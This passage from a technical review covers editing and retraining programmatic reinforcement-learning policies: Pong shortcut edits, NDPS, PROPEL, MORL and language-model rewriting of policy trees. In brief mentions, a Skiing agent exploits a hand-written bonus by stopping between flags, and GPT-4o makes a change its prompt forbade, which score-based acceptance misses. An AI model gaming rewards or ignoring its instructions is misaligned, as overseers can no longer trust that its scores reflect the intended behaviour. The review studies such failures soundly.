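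The added line is much easier to read than the code below it. Three of the original comparisons mix a horizontal coordinate of one object with a vertical coordinate of another, such as the vertical position of a shark minus the earlier horizontal position of an enemy submarine. CART selected these differences because they separated the teacher's actions, and they have no obvious meaning. Adding a new rule at the top of such a program is far easier than correcting a line inside it.

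The alternative is to change the reward and train again. For the similar fault in Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the new agents completed the level in every evaluation. Rewards written by hand can go wrong too. In Skiing, a bonus based on the distance to the next two flags produced an agent that stopped between them, so they had to add another bonus for speed.

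### Two programs for Tennis

Tennis is harder than Pong because the players also move towards and away from the net, and the agent sometimes plays above the net and sometimes below it. Kohler and colleagues distilled a separate 32-node program for each side and wrote a switch that chooses between them by testing whether Player.y − Enemy.y > 0. The combined policy outscored single programs of 32 and 64 nodes.

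The two programs together are about as large as the 64-node one, so the gain probably comes from the division rather than the size. CART could have chosen the same test by itself, since the difference was among its inputs. But it picks each test for its immediate benefit, so it can miss one whose benefit appears only further down the tree.

This change improved the ordinary score by adding a person's knowledge of the game, and there was no shortcut to remove. The switch depends on the opponent's position, which is a reliable guide in Tennis because the net always separates the players. An editor who deleted every reference to the opponent on principle would have broken this policy.

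### Testing where the two features come apart

Two policies can agree perfectly in ordinary conditions and still follow different rules. Kohler and colleagues also distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulator. The expert applies fixed amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The distilled program produced exactly the same amounts in the simulation, but two of its tests subtract the number of days since planting from a nitrogen value. An unusual nitrogen value could therefore make the program depart from the expert's rule.

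*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies this kind of dependence in agents that can call tools such as a search engine, and that may learn to call one whenever an irrelevant cue appears in a question. Such an agent can run a needless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so its reward doesn't expose the habit. The study therefore gives the agent each question with and without the cue, and measures how the cue changes its choice of tool.

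The same comparison is easy to make for a Pong program. Take $N$ recorded states, copy each one with a different value for Enemy.y and everything else unchanged, and count how often the action changes:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(s_k) \neq \pi(s'_k)\right].$$

Here $s'_k$ is the altered copy of state $s_k$, and the bracket is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 otherwise. For the edited Pong program, $D$ is zero because Enemy.y no longer appears in the program. This confirms that the old dependence is gone, but doesn't show that the new rule can win a game.

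Finding that out requires running the program in the game. NoEnemy would add nothing for this edit because it only hides the opponent, and a program that never reads the opponent's position acts the same whether or not the opponent is hidden. LazyEnemy is a better test because an opponent that stays still also changes how the rally goes.

A lower score in a changed game may only mean that the new game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore argue for testing on simplifications, meaning changes that don't make people play worse. In their study, people practised 15 Atari games and then played a changed version of each. Scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. Trained networks lost much of their score in most of these changed games.

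Random play can also earn different scores in the two versions, so Blüml and colleagues subtract it:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}.$$

$M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score of random play, each measured in the modified and the original game. The PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested in *HackAtari* scored 16.0 in ordinary Pong, where random play scores −20.7, and −12.6 in LazyEnemy, where random play scores −20.1. Their advantage over random play therefore shrinks from 36.7 points to 7.5, a change of −80%. For an edited program, the useful comparison is this percentage before and after the edit.

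Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may eventually become fitted to the well-known variations. Hand edits carry the same risk. Kohler and colleagues knew about LazyEnemy when they chose their edit, so a good result in a variation they hadn't considered would be stronger evidence. The collection now has more than 224 variations. Removing one known shortcut from a program doesn't rule out others, and readable policies often fail in these variations too. The SCoBots trees kept their losses below 30% in only nine of the 15 games.

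### An average can hide a bad edit

*When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) shows that judging an edit by how closely the new policy's behaviour resembles a trusted policy's can mislead. Its policies set hotel prices in a simulator, using a table that gives a target price for each combination of time, remaining rooms and market conditions. The starting policy charges one price throughout. Automatic editors then try to improve it using reports on how its prices differ from a benchmark policy's in 12 regions of the table. The editors receive no revenue figures and no benchmark prices for individual states.

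Zhu and Chang compare the shares of each price, $p(a)$ for the edited policy and $q(a)$ for the benchmark:

$$D_1(p,q) = \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. It is calculated in three ways: over all test episodes pooled together, within each episode and then averaged, and over the states that the benchmark visits. Revenue is the average per available room over 5,000 test episodes.

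| Policy | Revenue | Distance, pooled | Distance, per episode | Distance, benchmark's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 102.8 | 1.153 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Direct conversion of the reports | 107.9 | 0.485 | 0.685 | 1.108 |
| Tree search | 98.9 | 0.214 | 0.766 | 0.328 |
| Language model | 108.5 | 0.266 | 0.609 | 1.197 |
| Benchmark | 108.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree-search editor produced the policy most similar to the benchmark by two of the three distances, but that policy earned less than the one the editor started from. A pooled distance can miss such a failure because it doesn't account for when the policy uses each price. If the benchmark charges high prices in one episode and low prices in the next, a policy that does the reverse has a pooled distance of 0 and a per-episode distance of 2. Similarly, a Pong agent that moves up when it should move down, and down when it should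 move up, could use both actions as often as a good player does.

Looking only at the states the benchmark visits didn't help either. The language model's policy did worst on that measure but earned almost as much as the benchmark. An edited policy, like a copied one, reaches states that the benchmark doesn't.

Zhu and Chang also gave reports with shuffled region labels to the language model. The resulting policy still had a pooled distance of 0.294, but its revenue fell to 94.3. A comparable control for the Pong edit would replace some other variable with Ball.y. If that helped just as much in LazyEnemy, the explanation based on the opponent's paddle would be in doubt.

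The hotel results come from one simulator and one main run of the language model, and software, not people, made the edits. The tree search also had only a fifth of the language model's budget, although two other search programs with about the same budget as the model showed the same pattern. The warning applies more strongly to shortcuts. Zhu and Chang compare their policies with a benchmark that earns well, but the natural comparison for a distilled Pong program is its teacher, which may have the shortcut. A good edit should make the program act differently from such a teacher wherever the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights.

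### What 19 practitioners rated

Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four Pong policies: the INTERPRETER program, a set of polynomial equations from the INSIGHT method, a long list of numerical rules from SCoBots, and nine weighted logic rules from the NUDGE method. Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell which inputs mattered, follow how the policy used them, and check that it acted for the right reasons, and on how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings, with NUDGE second.

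These ratings are impressions, since the participants didn't edit a policy, predict its actions or look for a fault, and the form included a note that they need not read the policies carefully. They gave their highest trust rating to the *unedited* INTERPRETER program, which contained the shortcut (the test on Enemy.y), and the form had no question about whether they noticed it. The policies also differed greatly in length, so the ratings may reflect a preference for short policies as much as for Python.

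Kohler and colleagues also timed how quickly each policy chooses an action. For Pong, a tree took about 204 microseconds in a standard software library and about 10 as plain Python. Both forms contain the same tests, so most of that difference doesn't reflect how hard the policy is to understand. The unfolding step in their 2025 comparison reduces this problem. Neither the ratings nor the timings measure how often a person who doesn't already know about the Pong shortcut would find the line and choose the right replacement.

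## How are policies learned as programs, and where can a person step in?

Kohler and colleagues edited programs that were already finished. When a search builds the policy as a program from the start, a person can also step in earlier and limit what the search may return. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind and tested it mainly on a simulated racing car. The aim is to find the program $e^*$ with the highest expected return $R$ among all the programs that fit a person's outline:

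$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \in P(\mathcal{S})} R(e).$$

The outline $\mathcal{S}$ is called a *sketch*, and $P(\mathcal{S})$ is the set of programs it permits.

### The language, the sketch and the search

A program in this language takes the history of each sensor's readings and returns an action. It consists of numbers, variables, ordinary operators and two special functions. The function `peek` picks out one reading, such as the latest or the one before it, and `fold` combines a series of readings, for example by adding them up. A program can therefore react to how fast a reading is changing, even if no sensor measures that directly.

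The language allows too many programs for a search to try them all, so a person first writes a sketch. The racing sketch requires every program to consist of PID controllers, joined by if-then-else tests where needed. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard tool in control engineering, compares a reading with a target and adds up three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The search chooses the sensors, the tests and most of the numbers.

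The search is called Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS):

1. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning trains a neural teacher.
2. The teacher drives a lap, and NDPS records the sensor histories.
3. NDPS generates a pool of programs that imitate the teacher and starts from the one with the highest reward.
4. The current program drives a lap. For each moment of it, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken, as in DAgger.
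5. NDPS generates variants of the current program. It replaces the constants with blanks, deletes some expressions and regrows them by the rules of the sketch, trying short ones first.
6. It fills in the blanks by Bayesian optimization, a method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose which values to try next.
7. The variant closest to the teacher becomes the current program. If it earns more reward than its predecessor, the search goes back to step 4. Otherwise, NDPS returns the predecessor.

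The distance in step 7 is the total difference between the actions of the program $e$ and the teacher $e_{\mathcal{N}}$ over the recorded histories $\mathcal{H}$:

$$d(e_{\mathcal{N}}, e) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert e(h) - e_{\mathcal{N}}(h) \rVert.$$

NDPS uses this distance because the reward is a poor guide for moving from one program to the next. A small change in a constant can send the car into a wall, so the reward may change sharply where the distance changes only gradually.

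### A controller for a racing car

The car drives in TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator) and has 29 sensors. NDPS found one program for steering and another for acceleration. The acceleration program for a track called Aalborg looks like this in simplified notation:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001:
    target = 0.44
else:
    target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  * (target - RPM)
             + 0.01  * (sum of the last five errors, target - RPM)
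             + 48.79 * (previous RPM - RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line, and RPM is the engine speed. Suppose RPM has been steady at 0.42. On the centre line, the error is 0.02 and the output is about 0.08, so the car speeds up slightly. Away from the centre line, the error is −0.02 and the output is about −0.08, so the car eases off. If RPM had just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term would be −0.49, outweighing the other two.

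TrackPos runs from −1 to 1, so the first target, 0.44, applies in only a thousandth of that range. Someone who wants to change the car's usual speed should probably change 0.40 instead. The steering program for Aalborg is a single PID controller that reads only TrackPos, so the whole policy uses two of the 29 sensors.

Verma and colleagues also ran the search with parts of the method removed. These are the average lap times in minutes and seconds. A dash means 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

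| Policy | CG-Speedway-1 (easier) | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without if-tests | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without a teacher | 2:07.09 | – |
| NDPS without step 4 | – | – |
| NDPS without a sketch | – | – |

The programs were 13% slower than their teachers on one track and 45% slower on the other, but they finished all four tracks that neither had trained on, while the teachers crashed on all of them. The programs also handled faulty sensors better. When the RPM and TrackPos sensors each failed half the time, the teacher for CG-Speedway-1 crashed after 21 metres and the program after 1,976.

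### Which changes a later search can undo

A person can intervene in this process at five points:

| Point | Example | Effect of a later search |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Leave out a sensor | Must respect the change |
| Sketch | Require a PID controller in every branch | Must respect the change |
| Starting program | Supply a controller written by hand | May replace any part of it |
| Constants | Lower the target from 0.40 to 0.36 | Fits the constants again |
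| Finished code | Add a test above the controller | Ignores the change if it starts again from the teacher |

The language and the sketch limit every later search because NDPS builds all its candidate programs from the parts they permit. If the language has no TrackPos, no program can test it. Such limits can hurt or help. Forbidding if-tests made almost no difference to lap times on the easier track but added six seconds a lap on the harder one. Without the sketch, the search found no program that could finish a lap.

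Constants are not protected in this way. Suppose a person lowers 0.40 to 0.36, to make the car drive more slowly away from the centre line, and resumes the search from that program. The edit lowers the output by about 0.16 in each of those states (3.97 × 0.04, plus a little from the summed errors). If the old program matched the teacher there, step 6 can reduce the distance by restoring 0.40. NDPS then keeps the version that earns more reward, which will probably be the faster one because the reward includes speed. An edit that raises the reward is more likely to survive, because NDPS returns the edited program if the first variant earns no more. This follows from the algorithm, but Verma and colleagues did not resume a search from an edited program.

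To keep the search from changing the target, the person would have to write it into the sketch as a fixed number. Verma and colleagues describe the target as a known constant, but their program for Aalborg uses 0.44 and 0.40, and the one for CG-Speedway-1 uses 0.64 and 0.60. Anyone reusing the method should therefore check which numbers their version of the search can change.

Newer methods still fit constants automatically. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling problems, changes the program's structure by local search and sets its constants by Bayesian optimization. Other methods train the structure by gradient descent. In *DiPRL* (2026), training gradually narrows many possible structures to one. In the older method used for comparison, the choice of structure often stays open until a final extraction step, so a person has no single program to edit for most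 of training.

The starting program has a large effect on the result. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later racing study by Verma and colleagues, searches that started from a very simple hand-written program produced policies that could often finish difficult tracks, while searches that started from neural policies failed on several.

*Can You Improve My Code?* (Abdollahi, Ameen and colleagues, 2023) shows more clearly what such a search does to a person's code. In the study, 27 people wrote programs for one of two games, Lunar Lander or a driving game called Highway. A search method called POLIS then took one line at a time, kept the rest fixed and looked for a replacement that scored higher. It improved every program, often by a large margin, and often left most of the structure in place.

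POLIS keeps a line only if its search finds nothing better within the time limit. This gives little protection to an edit such as replacing Enemy.y with Ball.y, because both versions score almost the same in ordinary Pong and chance could decide which one it keeps. POLIS may also be biased towards the old line. Playing full games with every candidate would take too long, so it first shortlists the 20 that agree most often with a neural network's actions. If that network follows the opponent's paddle, lines that do the same are more likely to be shortlisted.

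### Is it the code or the inputs?

The racing programs finished on new tracks where their teachers crashed, but writing policies as code may explain only part of this advantage. In *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2025, revised 2026), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues repeated three well-known comparisons between programs and networks. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning conditions unlike those in training.) They concluded that much of the gap came from differences in how the policies were trained.

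For TORCS, Rajabpour and colleagues halved a weight in the reward so that the networks learned to drive more slowly. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete laps there, and 76% of those also finished on one new track and 69% on another. On Aalborg, only four of 15 networks learned to complete laps, but all four then finished on both new tracks. Programs from NDPS finished on the new tracks in all three runs. A cautious network can therefore generalise as well as a program, although training one is much less reliable. The researchers suspect that the programs transferred because NDPS could not optimise them well enough to drive at the car's limit. If so, a better search would produce programs that crash too, but the researchers did not test this.

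The second comparison used Karel, a robot that moves around a grid. Karel's programs can only test the cells next to the robot, such as whether the way ahead is clear, whereas some of the networks in the original comparison received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same local tests, plus its own previous action. After training on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells, the network also worked on grids of 100 by 100. A network that receives only nearby cells can learn a rule like "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. However, a more complex network with a memory had failed even with local inputs, so restricting the inputs was not enough by itself.

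Neither the programs nor the networks were clearly better at the third task, driving out of a parking space. The gaps between the parked cars were 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The programs' average success rate fell from 26% in training to 16% in the test, and the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. Two of the 30 programs solved every test case, and none of the networks did.

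Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that a type of policy can generalise if it can express a rule that generalises and the search can find that rule. One of their examples favours code. In a maze with wide corridors, a network with memory learned almost nothing, while a language model wrote a program that finds the shortest path by breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that works on a map of any size. However, that program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, so the inputs matter here too.

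The same doubt applies to edits. When Kohler and colleagues replaced Enemy.y in their Pong program, they removed the policy's only use of the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues had achieved the same thing by training without that input. A fair test of an edited program would therefore compare it with a network trained on the inputs the program still uses. If both do equally well in LazyEnemy, the restricted inputs explain the gain, and the readable code was useful mainly because it showed a person which input to remove.

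Code may still make some changes much easier. Rajabpour and colleagues needed a new reward and 30 training runs on the easier track to get a more cautious network, and 17 of those runs produced a car that couldn't complete a lap. In the program, a person can lower the target engine speed in a few seconds. It is unclear whether that would help the car on new tracks.

### A tree that a language model rewrites

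In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, a language model does the work of the search. The model, GPT-4o, writes a policy for Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver onion soup together. It goes through ten rounds of revision:

1. GPT-4o writes two trees in plain text. One predicts what the partner will do next, and the other chooses the agent's action.
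2. GPT-4o translates the trees into Python.
3. The program plays with a partner, and the system keeps a log of the game.
4. If the score is at least as high as the best so far, the system accepts the new trees. Otherwise, it goes back to the last accepted ones.
5. GPT-4o reads the log, picks the most harmful branch and describes how to change it. The next round starts from this description and the accepted trees.

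The revisions raised the average score in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, where the players have to pass ingredients across a counter, the unrevised trees did slightly better.

Nobody edited a tree by hand in these experiments, but the procedure would do little to protect such an edit. GPT-4o writes out both trees in full every round. It is instructed to leave the other branches alone, but no code compares the new tree with the old one. A new tree is accepted even if its score only equals the old one's, so a line that doesn't affect the score can disappear unnoticed, and the next round starts without it. If each rewrite had a 95% chance of keeping a given line, the line would survive ten accepted rewrites only about 60% of the time.

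The printed trees include a case where GPT-4o did not follow its instructions. The prompt for step 5 forbids any change that makes the agent pick up an onion while holding a dish, since a player can carry only one item. Yet one accepted change makes the agent do this when no soup is ready and all the pots are idle, and that change is still in the final tree. The score rose anyway, so the acceptance test didn't catch the error.

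A line can also stay in the tree but have no effect. In the final tree, one rule for an empty-handed agent appears to cover every possible case, but several more such rules follow it. The prompt tells GPT-4o to write the tree as a chain of if and elif statements, in which only the first matching rule applies. The later rules would then never run, and neither would a similar rule that a person added below them.

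Models newer than GPT-4o also change more code than they need to. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python programs, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. In one example, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line fault by deleting five lines and adding 60. On average, the repairs that worked changed about 20 more words and symbols per 100 than necessary. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced this excess by a third, to about 13. Comparisons make up most of a policy tree, and faulty comparisons were among the faults that led to the most unnecessary changes. The newest models did not always make fewer unnecessary changes than the ones they replaced.

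Selecting programs by score can lead to worse performance on new games. Farmer (2026), in *EliteTable*, had a language model write and revise control programs and kept the ten with the highest scores. A newly edited program ranked above an older one with the same score. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, all ten searches found a program with the maximum score in the first round, whereas NDPS had fallen short of the pass mark for an earlier version of the task in 2018. On Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a jointed arm, the best programs improved on the ten games used for selection, but six of the ten searches ended with a program that did worse on 100 new games. A line written by a person is at particular risk of being removed if it matters only in situations outside the selection games, because removing it doesn't lower the score.

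A check on behaviour could catch some of these losses. *SCOPE* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes one for robot programs that a language model revises. The system records every command and response in a successful run. When it accepts a changed program, it chooses up to three past successful runs and feeds their recorded responses to the new program. If the new program issues the same commands to the end, it would have succeeded in that run too, provided that the recording is complete and nothing depends on chance. A replay takes about 5 to 7% as long as the original run.

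For the Pong edit, someone could record the edited program playing LazyEnemy and replay that game after every rewrite. A mismatch would show that the policy now acts differently in the situation the edit was meant for, though the new action might be just as good. In Shu and colleagues' system, a mismatch only gives the language model more information for its next repair and does not block the new program.

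## Can an edited program be turned back into a network and trained further?

NDPS, POLIS and the language-model methods all improve a policy by trying new versions of its code. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers at once, but it needs a policy whose output changes smoothly with those numbers, and an if-test makes the output jump. One way around this is to turn the edited program into a network, train the network and extract a program again. Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018) proposed such a loop, with human editing as one of the steps, in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*.

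### From network to program and back

They call the loop MORL, for mixed optimization for reinforcement learning. One round has four steps:

1. **Synthesis:** a method such as VIPER or NDPS extracts a program $P_t$ from the network $\pi_t$.
2. **Repair:** a person, or a repair tool that works from a safety rule, changes $P_t$ into $P'_t$.
3. **Imitation:** a network with random weights learns to copy the actions of $P'_t$, which gives $\pi'_t$.
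4. **Policy optimization:** gradient-based reinforcement learning trains $\pi'_t$ on the reward, which gives $\pi_{t+1}$.

Step 3 is distillation in reverse, with the program as the teacher. After it, many weights together produce the edited behaviour, so nobody can point to the edit as a single line or lock it, and step 4 can change all of those weights. A user who is satisfied with the policy may stop before step 4.

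Bhupatiraju and colleagues tried this on CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to balance a pole and each step earns one point, up to 200. They began with a decision tree that kept the pole up for about nine steps. They edited it by hand, first to make the cart move in the direction the pole is leaning, and then further to produce a near-optimal tree. They then copied each tree into a network and trained the network with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update.

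| Version | Score of the tree | Network after copying | Network after 25 rounds of TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.28 | 10.64 | 38.65 |
| First repair | 104.0 | 66 | 79.03 |
| Further repair | 200.0 | 185 | 176.8 |

They report that training from the original tree took about ten times as long to reach near-optimal play as training from a repaired one. That comparison overstates the benefit of the repairs, because the original tree was worse than pushing the cart at random, which usually keeps the pole up for about 20 steps. The experiment did not include a run starting from an ordinary untrained network.

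The first repaired tree lost more than a third of its score when it was copied into a network, and after 25 rounds of training both repaired policies still performed worse as networks than they had as trees. Anyone who needed a good CartPole policy would have done better to keep the final tree. Part of the loss probably comes from the copying method, which fitted the network only to the program's recorded actions. Bhupatiraju and colleagues note that better methods exist, and DAgger is an obvious candidate.

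The researchers made every repair by hand and never extracted a program from a retrained network, so the experiment can't show whether an edit would survive a full round of retraining and extraction. It also tested an easy case. The first repair raised the score from 9 to 104, so training on the score was likely to preserve it. The Pong edit would be a harder test because it hardly changes the ordinary score.

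A newer technique might avoid the loss from copying. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small policy networks as text and asked it to repair them. A single reply raised a MountainCar policy's success rate at driving its car up the hill from 0% to 100% over 1,024 episodes. Another raised the success rate of a lunar lander that only hovered from 0% to 85.6%. All the repaired networks implement known textbook controllers, so the model was in effect writing short programs into the weights. A language model might be able to write an edited Pong program into a network in the same way. But the success rates were measured before any further training, which could change these weights like any others.

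### PROPEL keeps the program and trains a correction

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* takes a different route, called PROPEL. Instead of copying the program into a network, PROPEL keeps the program and adds a network's output to it:

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the program, $f$ is the network and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The actions must be numbers that can be added, such as steering angles. PROPEL can start from a hand-written program. It has no step for human repair, but a person could edit the program between rounds.

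Each round begins with the *update*. PROPEL gives $f$ random weights and trains it by gradient descent while the program stays fixed:

$$f_j = f_{j-1} - \eta\lambda\,\nabla J(\pi + \lambda f_{j-1}).$$

$J$ is the expected total cost, which training tries to lower, and $\eta$ is the step size. The program's if-tests cause no trouble here because the fixed policy doesn't depend on the network's weights and therefore drops out of the gradient, as Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Residual Policy Learning*, a study of the same kind of sum in robotics. The network can be trained as if the program were part of the environment.

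The *projection* step then turns the summed policy $h$ back into a program. PROPEL runs $h$ in the environment and fits a program to the actions $h$ takes, using a synthesis method like those in NDPS or VIPER. It then improves this program with DAgger, using $h$ as the teacher.

The last program becomes the $\pi$ of the next round, which starts with a new random correction. According to Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, PROPEL keeps its neural policy from differing too much from what a program can express. NDPS, by contrast, imitates a teacher that was trained without regard to the program, so the teacher may do things that no short program can.

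### How much a correction can override

The answer depends partly on $\lambda$. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value for robots that learn a correction on top of a fixed policy. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the correction changes each action by at most 0.1 if $f$ outputs values between −1 and 1.

Small changes to each action can still greatly improve the result. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) scaled the correction by 0.1 for a robot that inserts a peg into a hole with 0.2 mm of clearance, and training the correction raised the success rate from 5% to about 99%. But in a task where the robot hangs a mug on a rack, the fixed policy used both of the rack's pegs, and the corrected policy still did, because the reward didn't favour either peg.

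Silver and colleagues trained a network to make larger corrections to a hand-written policy. The policy pushed a block to a target, but when they cut the block's friction coefficient from 1.0 to 0.18, it pushed the block off the table. After a million simulated steps, the network had learned to counteract the faulty pushes, although the hand-written code had not changed. They describe the output of a poor starting policy as merely "hints" for exploration. A network could likewise learn to counteract a hand-edited line that lowers reward.

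A tight limit also has a drawback. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) argues that a fixed limit can rule out the best actions, which may be far from those of the original policy. *Policy Decorator* (2024) also found that choosing the right limit can be crucial in tasks that need precision.

PROPEL's update also borrows from Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, who average a learned policy $u_\theta$ with a hand-written controller $u_{\text{prior}}$:

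$$u(s) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa}\,u_\theta(s) + \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,u_{\text{prior}}(s).$$

A larger $\kappa$ gives the hand-written controller more influence, the reverse of PROPEL's $\lambda$. With $\kappa = 4$, the controller supplies 80% of each action. The random variation that training passes on to the policy falls to a twenty-fifth, but the final policy may also keep up to 80% of the controller's distance from the best policy. One version of the method adjusts $\kappa$ automatically, lowering it in states where the learner predicts future rewards well. A hand edit in the controller would therefore tend to lose influence as training went on.

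An untrained correction can spoil a good program at the start of training. Silver and colleagues set the network's last layer to zero, so that the combined policy initially acts exactly like the fixed one. They also train the value estimate by itself before they start training the correction. Ma and colleagues found that this separate phase didn't help in their setup and often slowed learning. They got better results by first recording the fixed policy's own behaviour, for 20,000 steps by default, and learning from those records alongside new ones. Without those records, training failed completely on the hardest of their three test tasks.

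### What the convergence result promises

Verma and colleagues prove a bound on PROPEL's regret, which is the average loss of the programs from all rounds minus the loss of the best program in the language. The bound shrinks as the number of rounds grows, down to a floor that depends on two errors: how far each projection is from the closest program, and the bias in the gradient estimates. These errors don't build up across rounds. Noisier gradient estimates make the bound larger.

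The proof assumes that the cost is convex in the policy, meaning that the cost of a blend of two policies is never higher than the average of their costs. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, a car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, but it will hit the obstacle if it follows the average of the two steering commands.

The more important limitation for someone who has edited a program is that the bound concerns the best program for the training task and does not guarantee that any particular line will be kept. If the best program for ordinary Pong uses the opponent's paddle, successful convergence would undo an edit that removed the paddle from the program.

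### What happened to a hand-written driver

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five tracks in the TORCS racing simulator, with 25 runs per track. PROPEL started from a simple hand-written PID controller. The table shows median lap times in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. A dash means more than half the runs crashed. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is the method that trained the networks.

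| Track | Hand-written controller | DDPG network | NDPS program | PROPEL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 312.9 (0%) | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) |
| E-Road | 322.6 (0%) | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244.2 (0%) | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340.3 (0%) | – (68%) | – (68%) | 124.6 (16%) |
| Alpine-2 | 402.9 (0%) | – (92%) | – (92%) | 256.6 (16%) |

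PROPEL's programs were faster than those from NDPS on every track and crashed much less often. A version of PROPEL that learned trees was faster still, but crashed in up to 36% of runs. PROPEL also beat NDPS on two classic control tasks. In MountainCar, it raised a starting program's score from 0.59 to 95.63, while NDPS reached 66.98. In Pendulum, where scores closer to zero are better, PROPEL improved the score from −875.53 to −187.71, while NDPS reached −435.71.

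The hand-written controller was very slow, but it never crashed. After training, between one and four of the 25 programs for each track crashed. Verma and colleagues also ran the programs on tracks not used in training. The programs finished most of their runs in only ten of the 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track. DDPG networks did so in two, so the programs still transferred better.

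These measurements are evidence that PROPEL can lose a useful property of hand-written code. The reward favored speed, and the controller was probably reliable largely because it drove slowly. However, the experiment doesn't track any single edited line, and the reward at least partly encourages reliability, since a crashed car stops collecting reward. An edit whose effect isn't reflected in the reward could be more likely to be lost.

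### One edited line, followed through a round

Nobody in these studies traced a hand-edited line through PROPEL, so what follows is reasoning from the algorithm, with invented numbers. Imagine a version of Pong in which the paddle can move at any speed, and a person who has replaced the opponent's height with the ball's:

```
old line:     speed = 2 * (Enemy.y - Player.y)
edited line:  speed = 2 * (Ball.y  - Player.y)
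```

During the update, the edited line stays exactly as the person wrote it. The network, however, also receives Enemy.y and can learn any correction within its limit, here 0.1. Suppose that it learns to reproduce the old line as closely as it can. The paddle is at a height of 0.10 in both of these states:

| | Ordinary rally | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the ball | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Height of the opponent's paddle | 0.26 | −0.50 |
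| Speed from the edited line | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Speed with the correction | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Speed from the old line | 0.32 | −1.20 |

In the ordinary rally, the ball and the opponent's paddle are so close that a correction of −0.08 cancels the edit. In LazyEnemy, restoring the old behaviour would take a correction of −1.60, far beyond the limit, so the paddle still moves towards the ball.

The projection removes that safeguard. It takes the language and the actions of the summed policy as inputs, but not the previous program, so it has no record of which line a person wrote. If all the data come from ordinary rallies like this one, the old line fits the recorded speeds perfectly and the edited line is slightly off. The synthesis method would then be likely to put Enemy.y back into the program. In LazyEnemy, the new program would send the paddle away from the ball at full strength, because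 the limit of 0.1 applied only to the correction. The next round of training would start from this program.

The edited line may survive. If the correction ignores the opponent, the recorded speeds will fit Ball.y better, and the projection will probably produce a similar line again, perhaps with 1.9 or 2.1 in place of 2. But the line would survive only because it fits the data, since PROPEL has no mechanism to protect it.

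### What would protect the line

Protecting the edit would require changes to both steps, though this is again an inference, not an experimental result. The projection step would need limits on what it can write. As with NDPS, a person could remove Enemy.y from the language or write the edited line into a sketch. The sketch would also have to specify when the line applies. Otherwise, the synthesis method could add a test above the line that sends every state elsewhere, so the line would never run.

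The correction also needs to be restricted, especially if someone plans to use the summed policy itself. Otherwise the network can keep reacting to the opponent even though the program doesn't. Removing Enemy.y from the network's inputs prevents this, but it isn't enough by itself, because the projection could still produce a program that uses Enemy.y as a stand-in for the ball.

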